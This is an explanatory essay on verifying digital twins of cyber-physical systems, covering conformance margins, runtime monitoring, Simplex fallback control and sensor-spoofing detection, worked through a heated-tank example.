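Sirjani, Khamespanah and Lee, in *Model Checking Software in Cyberphysical Systems*, describe a small program meant to keep a train from moving with its door unlocked. One variable records whether the door is locked and another whether the train is moving. A model checker can prove that the program never combines "moving" with "unlocked". But if nobody knows how long the real bolt takes to slide after the variable changes, the proof gives little assurance that the real door is locked when the train moves. Sirjani and colleagues stress that a proof holds for the model, and that confidence in the physical system requires a separate judgement of how faithful the model is.

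When software only computes, engineers can mostly ignore this gap, because processors are designed to do exactly what the program specifies. The gap matters more for a plant, because a tank modelled as losing a tenth of its heat every second was not designed to lose exactly that amount.

### Description or specification

In *Modeling in Engineering and Science* (Communications of the ACM), Edward Lee distinguishes two uses of models. Engineers use a model as a specification that the thing they build must match, so if a chip doesn't behave like its logic diagram, the manufacturer throws away the chip and keeps the diagram. Scientists use a model as a description that must match the thing being studied, so if a gas didn't follow Boyle's law, which relates its pressure to its volume, we would consider the law wrong.

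A digital twin is both a specification and a description. Its controller half is a specification, because the code on the plant's computer should do what the Lustre program does. Its plant half starts as a description, since 0.9 came from measuring a tank. But once someone has used 0.9 to prove a temperature limit, the number becomes a requirement on the tank as well. Suppose deposits build up on the tank's wall (fouling), and the extra insulation raises the share of heat the tank keeps from 0.9 to 0.92. An engineer would respond by cleaning the tank rather than correcting the twin as a scientist would.

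Lee thinks that most modelers use both styles without knowing which one they are using. This confusion can be dangerous for a twin because the two styles require opposite repairs. A related key open question in *Modeling of, for, and with Digital Twins* is how far a twin's software models relate to the engineering models of the physical system.

### Conformance with a margin

Conformance is a specified relation between the behaviours of two systems. In its simplest form, two deterministic systems conform with margin ε if, given the same inputs, their outputs always stay within ε of each other. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) starts from this definition and treats the initial conditions as part of the input.

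A margin on values alone is too strict when a value jumps. Suppose the cut-out that disconnects the heater opens after 0.44 seconds in the twin and after 0.46 seconds in the plant. For 0.02 seconds, the plant's heater is at 10 and the twin's is at 0, so ε would have to be 10. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) therefore adds a margin τ on time. For every value in one record, the other record must contain a value within ε of it, at most τ earlier or later. With τ at 0.05 seconds, the delay in the cut-out no longer requires ε to be 10.

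A proof that the twin meets a requirement carries over to a conforming plant if it leaves enough slack. In Signal Temporal Logic, this slack is called robustness. It is positive when a run meets the requirement and grows as the run moves further from violating it. For "the temperature never exceeds 60", the robustness is 60 minus the highest temperature. If the twin's robustness is greater than ε, the plant also meets the requirement. Qin and colleagues call this transference.

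Deadlines need slack in time as well. Starting at 20 degrees, the twin reaches 46.7 at tick 4. If the plant conforms to within 1 degree and one tick, it must be at 45.7 or more at some moment between ticks 3 and 5, so it meets the requirement to reach 45 within five ticks. The margins must also cover the twin's numerical errors, such as those from a long co-simulation step.

### The fouled tank

The tank's contract still allows heating of up to 6 at readings of 54 or more. On the fouled tank, this can raise the temperature from 60 to 61.2 in one tick, as it can with the simple controller capped at 6.

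The learned rule heats much less than the contract allows. Even with fouling and the worst sensor error, it takes a tank at 60 to only 55.7, and its proof holds for any retention up to 0.99. The network is still safe, but an engineer who relied on the contract no longer has a proof of that safety.

How well the fouled tank conforms to its twin depends on the controller. Under the learned rule, with an exact sensor and a start at 20, the twin settles at 50 and the tank at 51.7, and they always stay less than 2 degrees apart. With the heater fixed at 6, they end up 15 degrees apart. With full heating they would end up 25 degrees apart, so a margin that covers every possible input is too wide to be useful here. A margin engineers measured under one controller may not apply to a retrained one. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024)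 emphasises that a twin's model should be fit for its purpose, and a new controller can change that purpose.

It's often better to put the uncertainty inside the twin by making the retention an input with a stated range, like the sensor error. The proof then has to cover the whole range. If the retention can be as high as 0.92, the contract needs a cap of 4.8 from a reading of 53. The learned rule satisfies this too, because it sends at most 3.5 from there. But someone still has to show that the real tank stays inside the range.

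### What measurements can establish

Testing cannot prove conformance, however many runs stay within the margin, but a single run in which plant and twin differ by more than the margin refutes it.

Engineers can at least search deliberately for bad inputs. Abbas and colleagues run a model and its implementation side by side and use an optimiser to find a starting state and an input that make their outputs diverge. They can also search for the smallest bound on the difference that no test exceeds. A search that finds no violation gives only a probabilistic guarantee. They argue that the comparison is worth making even when engineers could test the requirement directly, because complex systems have a lot of behaviour that no written requirement covers. If the implementation stays close to a trusted model, its unspecified behaviour should be familiar too.

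A more basic obstacle is that even unlimited records of what operators did in ordinary operation can't certify a twin as correct without further assumptions, as Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*. They call a twin correct if it predicts the right distribution of outcomes for every sequence of actions.

Suppose the tank's operators usually choose full heating when cold liquid flows in, and that no sensor records the inflow. In the records, a tank at 40 degrees under full heating averages 43 degrees one tick later, so a twin trained on them predicts 43. If a neural controller heats fully when there is no inflow, the tank reaches 46. More records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the inflow affected both the operators' choice and the resulting temperature.

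Cornish and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this problem. Engineers can choose the actions at random, as in a medical trial, but this is awkward for a plant in production. The problem also doesn't arise if each measurement follows exactly from earlier recorded measurements and actions. Cornish and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in some physics and engineering settings. It holds for a clean tank with an exact sensor and no inflow, but once the tank fouls, it holds only if someone records the fouling.

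Without such assumptions, the records can still prove a twin wrong. Suppose the operators chose full heating in 80% of the cases where the tank was at 40, and the tank then averaged 43. Nobody knows what full heating would have done in the other 20%, but the tank always stays between 0 and 100. The average under full heating is therefore at least 0.8 × 43 + 0.2 × 0 = 34.4 and at most 0.8 × 43 + 0.2 × 100 = 54.4. A twin that predicts an average of 55 is wrong, whatever the hidden causes. The test never rejects a correct twin, but it may pass many wrong ones, since predictions of 43 and 46 both fall within the bounds. Cornish and colleagues developed tighter bounds for longer sequences of actions and applied them to a simulator of human physiology, using records from intensive care.

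Statistical methods can support a weaker claim with finite data. For systems with random behaviour, Qin and colleagues require the distance between two runs to stay below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They estimate ε with conformal prediction, which ranks the distances in past runs. Suppose engineers run plant and twin together 99 times and the largest gap is 0.8 degrees. If the next run comes from the same conditions, it is as likely as any other to have the largest gap of the hundred, so the chance that its gap exceeds 0.8 degrees is at most 1%. If the twin provably stays below 59.2 degrees, the plant stays below 60 in the next run with at least 99% probability. At one run per day, this still allows an average of three or four exceptions per year.

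Comparing the overall statistics of plant and twin would be less informative. Qin and colleagues show that two systems can have identical distributions while their individual runs are far apart. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions, can also be infinite for two systems that always stay close, for instance if the twin is always at exactly 50 and the plant always at exactly 50.1. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) compares two models only on a chosen set of requirements, which is enough if that set includes every requirement that matters.

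All of these probabilities assume that conditions stay the same, so ninety-nine runs with a clean tank guarantee nothing about a fouled one. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) warns that earlier methods for checking running systems lose their guarantees when the deployed system behaves differently from the design-time system.

### Checking while the plant runs

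The main response to this problem is to keep checking the contract during operation. A monitor can compare the reading with the command at every tick. If the reading is 54 or more and the command is above 6, the controller has broken its guarantee.

Detecting that the tank has changed is harder. The monitor can use the latest reading and command to predict the next reading, then subtract the prediction from the actual reading. If 0.9 is still right, the difference comes only from the two sensor errors and is at most 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 degrees. Fouling that raises 0.9 to 0.92 adds only about 1 degree to the difference at normal temperatures, so sensor errors can hide it.

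Averaging the differences makes the fouling visible. A sensor error e adds e to one difference and subtracts 0.9e from the next, leaving only 0.1e in the total. Over N ticks, sensor errors can shift the average difference by at most 0.1 + 1.8/N. The monitor can raise an alarm whenever the average exceeds this bound, and a correct twin will never set it off. The last column applies while the tank is at 50 degrees or more.

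| Ticks averaged | Alarm threshold in degrees | Alarm is certain if retention exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.976 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.912 |
| 100 | 0.118 | 0.905 |

A retention of 0.901 could go undetected forever, because at 50 degrees a constant sensor error of half a degree has the same effect on the average. The proof therefore has to cover retentions up to 0.905, and the contract's cap has to be 5.7 instead of 6. The monitor covers the rest. It replaces an assumption about the tank's whole future with a range of retentions narrow enough for a proof. This works for fouling that grows over weeks, but a sudden fault could overheat the tank before the hundred seconds are up.

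### Handing over in time

The usual protection against sudden trouble is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a small decision program that chooses between them at every tick. The complex controller can be an unverified neural network.

The switch comes early enough only if the simple controller can keep the plant safe from every state in which it might take over. The decision program must therefore switch to the simple controller immediately if the network's next command could take the plant outside those states before the next check. It has to allow for the sensor error, any delay, and commands already on their way.

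For the tank, the simple controller can switch the heater off, after which the temperature only falls. When the reading is r, the tank's temperature is at most r + 1, and a command u can raise it to at most r + 1 + u, even with perfect insulation. The decision program passes on the network's command if this sum is at most 60, and otherwise switches the heater off. The tank's temperature therefore never exceeds 60, whatever the network does and however thick the deposits are.

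This argument doesn't use the number 0.9. It does assume that the plant's sensor is accurate to 1 degree and that its heater delivers no more than commanded. These assumptions are easier to check than a complete model of the plant's behaviour. The protection also has little effect on normal operation, because the learned rule passes the test at every reading up to 58.

If commands act one tick late, the sum must also include the stored command. At a reading of 50, with a stored command of 5 and a new one of 5, the sum is 51 + 5 + 5 = 61, so the heater would switch off during normal operation. Assuming a retention of at most 0.92 lowers the worst case to 52.8, but the safety of the switch then depends on that number again.

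Switching off also leaves the tank cold. A fallback that heats at a constant 4 would keep a clean tank at 40, but it is safe only for retentions up to about 0.933. So a more useful fallback may require more knowledge of the plant.

### A smart house at Mälardalen University

Naeem and colleagues built a similar switch into their model house. One contract requires the fan to start above 30°C, and another requires it to stop below 25°C. Their contracts for the twin's predictions use the average error over a window, much as the tank's monitor does.

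In the fault tests, the observer detected contract violations within one sampling cycle, and the twin's controller then took over. Control returns to the physical controller after a set period without violations. The twin's fan signal was late at first, but it matched the physical controller's much better after the researchers gave the network delayed temperature values as input.

The temperature model, which predicts the next reading from the last three, was less accurate. It followed the general trend but with deviations and occasional spikes, which Naeem and colleagues attribute mainly to sensor noise, limited training data and the missing fan input. They give no error figures, so it's hard to judge how long the house could safely run on predictions.

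The fallback controller in this design is a neural network that imitates the original, rather than a simpler controller with a proof, as in Simplex. It may therefore repeat the original's mistakes.

Replacing a sensor with a prediction also removes the feedback that corrects a wrong model. Suppose the fouled tank loses its sensor and the controller uses the old twin's temperature instead. The twin settles at 50, so the controller keeps the heater at 5. The real tank, which now keeps 0.92 of its heat, warms towards 5/0.08 = 62.5 while the twin still shows 50. Switching the heater off when the sensor fails would be safer.

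### False readings

The sensor's guarantee of accuracy to within 1 degree covers ordinary errors, but an attacker who can change messages on the plant's network can make the reported temperature wrong by any amount.

*CRYSTAL Framework* (Moradi, Abbaspour Asadollah and colleagues, 2023) detects such attacks with a "Tiny Digital Twin". It first models the plant, sensors and controllers as components that exchange timed messages, and a model checker lists every state the model can reach. Another tool then removes the events a monitor can't observe but keeps every possible sequence of observable ones. For a room with a heating and cooling unit, this reduces the model from 799 states to 125.

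The monitor, which runs in Lingua Franca, sits between the controllers and the sensors and actuators, and follows the messages through the remaining states. If a message doesn't match any step the twin allows at that point, the monitor raises an alarm, and it can block a faulty command.

Moradi and colleagues simulated attacks on three systems, using only attacks that had broken a safety requirement in the model checker.

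| System | Harmful attacks | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumatic pick-and-place machine | 664 | 505 |
| Room temperature control | 270 | 151 |
| Water treatment | 29 | 15 |

In the pneumatic machine, the monitor caught all 268 attacks that only falsified one sensor's readings. The model determines where each cylinder should be at each moment, so a false position is detectable. The monitor directly detected none of the 87 attacks on a single cylinder, because the command on the network was correct and the wrong movement showed up only in later sensor reports.

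In the heated room, the twin caught all 68 attacks on the controller but only 52 of 128 on the sensor. The room has a window, so the model lets the weather change the temperature slightly. After a reading of 21, the next can be 20, 21 or 22, so a false 24 sets off the alarm but a false 22 passes. A stricter twin would catch more attacks, but would also raise more false alarms on a real plant, where conditions never match the model exactly.

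A monitor can also miss an attack completely if it reads the same false data as the controller. Suppose an attacker intercepts the fouled tank's readings and replaces them with those a clean tank would give. The reading settles at 50 and the command at 5, every prediction matches the readings exactly, and the contract holds. The Simplex rule computes 50 + 1 + 5 = 56 and passes the command on, while the real tank again warms towards 62.5.

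This attack would fail on a clean tank. If the false readings follow the twin's equation, their distance from the true temperature shrinks by a tenth every tick, so they soon become nearly accurate. The attack needs a second fault, such as the fouling, which the false readings then conceal.

Comparing the same messages cannot reveal this, so the remedy is a measurement sent by another route. A second thermometer with its own wire to the monitor would show the difference, and a mechanical cut-out at 58 degrees would disconnect the heater without using the network. Moradi and colleagues suggest dividing the network into separate segments and protecting individual devices.

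### Twins that recalibrate themselves

de Conto, Genest and colleagues (2026), in *Building real-time digital twin instances with Function+Data Flow*, divide the building of a twin into four phases. Engineers first create a detailed simulation, then a faster version, often with machine learning. They fit this version to a particular plant using past data, and finally update it continuously from live data.

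Continuously updating the twin keeps its predictions accurate, but it can prevent the monitor from detecting changes in the plant. Suppose the twin estimates the tank's retention from recent readings. As the deposits grow, the estimate rises from 0.9 to 0.92 and the predictions stay correct, so the average difference between predictions and readings remains near zero. The contract now permits 61.2 degrees, but the monitor raises no alarm because the twin it uses for comparison has changed along with the tank.

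Updating the twin can also attribute a fault to the wrong part. Suppose a faulty relay makes the heater add 1 more than each command, even when it is commanded off. Under the learned rule, the tank settles at 51.7, almost exactly where the fouled tank does. If only the twin's retention can be adjusted, updating sets it to 0.919, and the twin then predicts the steady temperature perfectly. A maintenance crew that relies on this number will clean a tank that isn't fouled. Switching the heater off for twenty seconds would distinguish the two faults, because the fouled tank would cool to about 10 degrees and the one with the faulty relay to about 15. Ordinary operation may never include such a test. Updating will also fit the twin to false readings.

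One remedy is to repeat the proof after every update, as with a controller that keeps learning, provided the proof runs faster than the plant changes. With a retention of 0.92, the proof from the contract fails but the proof for the learned rule succeeds, which is useful to know before deciding whether to clean the tank.

Another option is to keep two twins. One is a scientific model, which updates itself and is used for prediction. The other is an engineering model, which stays fixed at the values the proof covers and which the tank has to match. A monitor compares their parameters. If the estimated retention passes 0.905, it alerts the operators, even though the updated twin still predicts every reading correctly.
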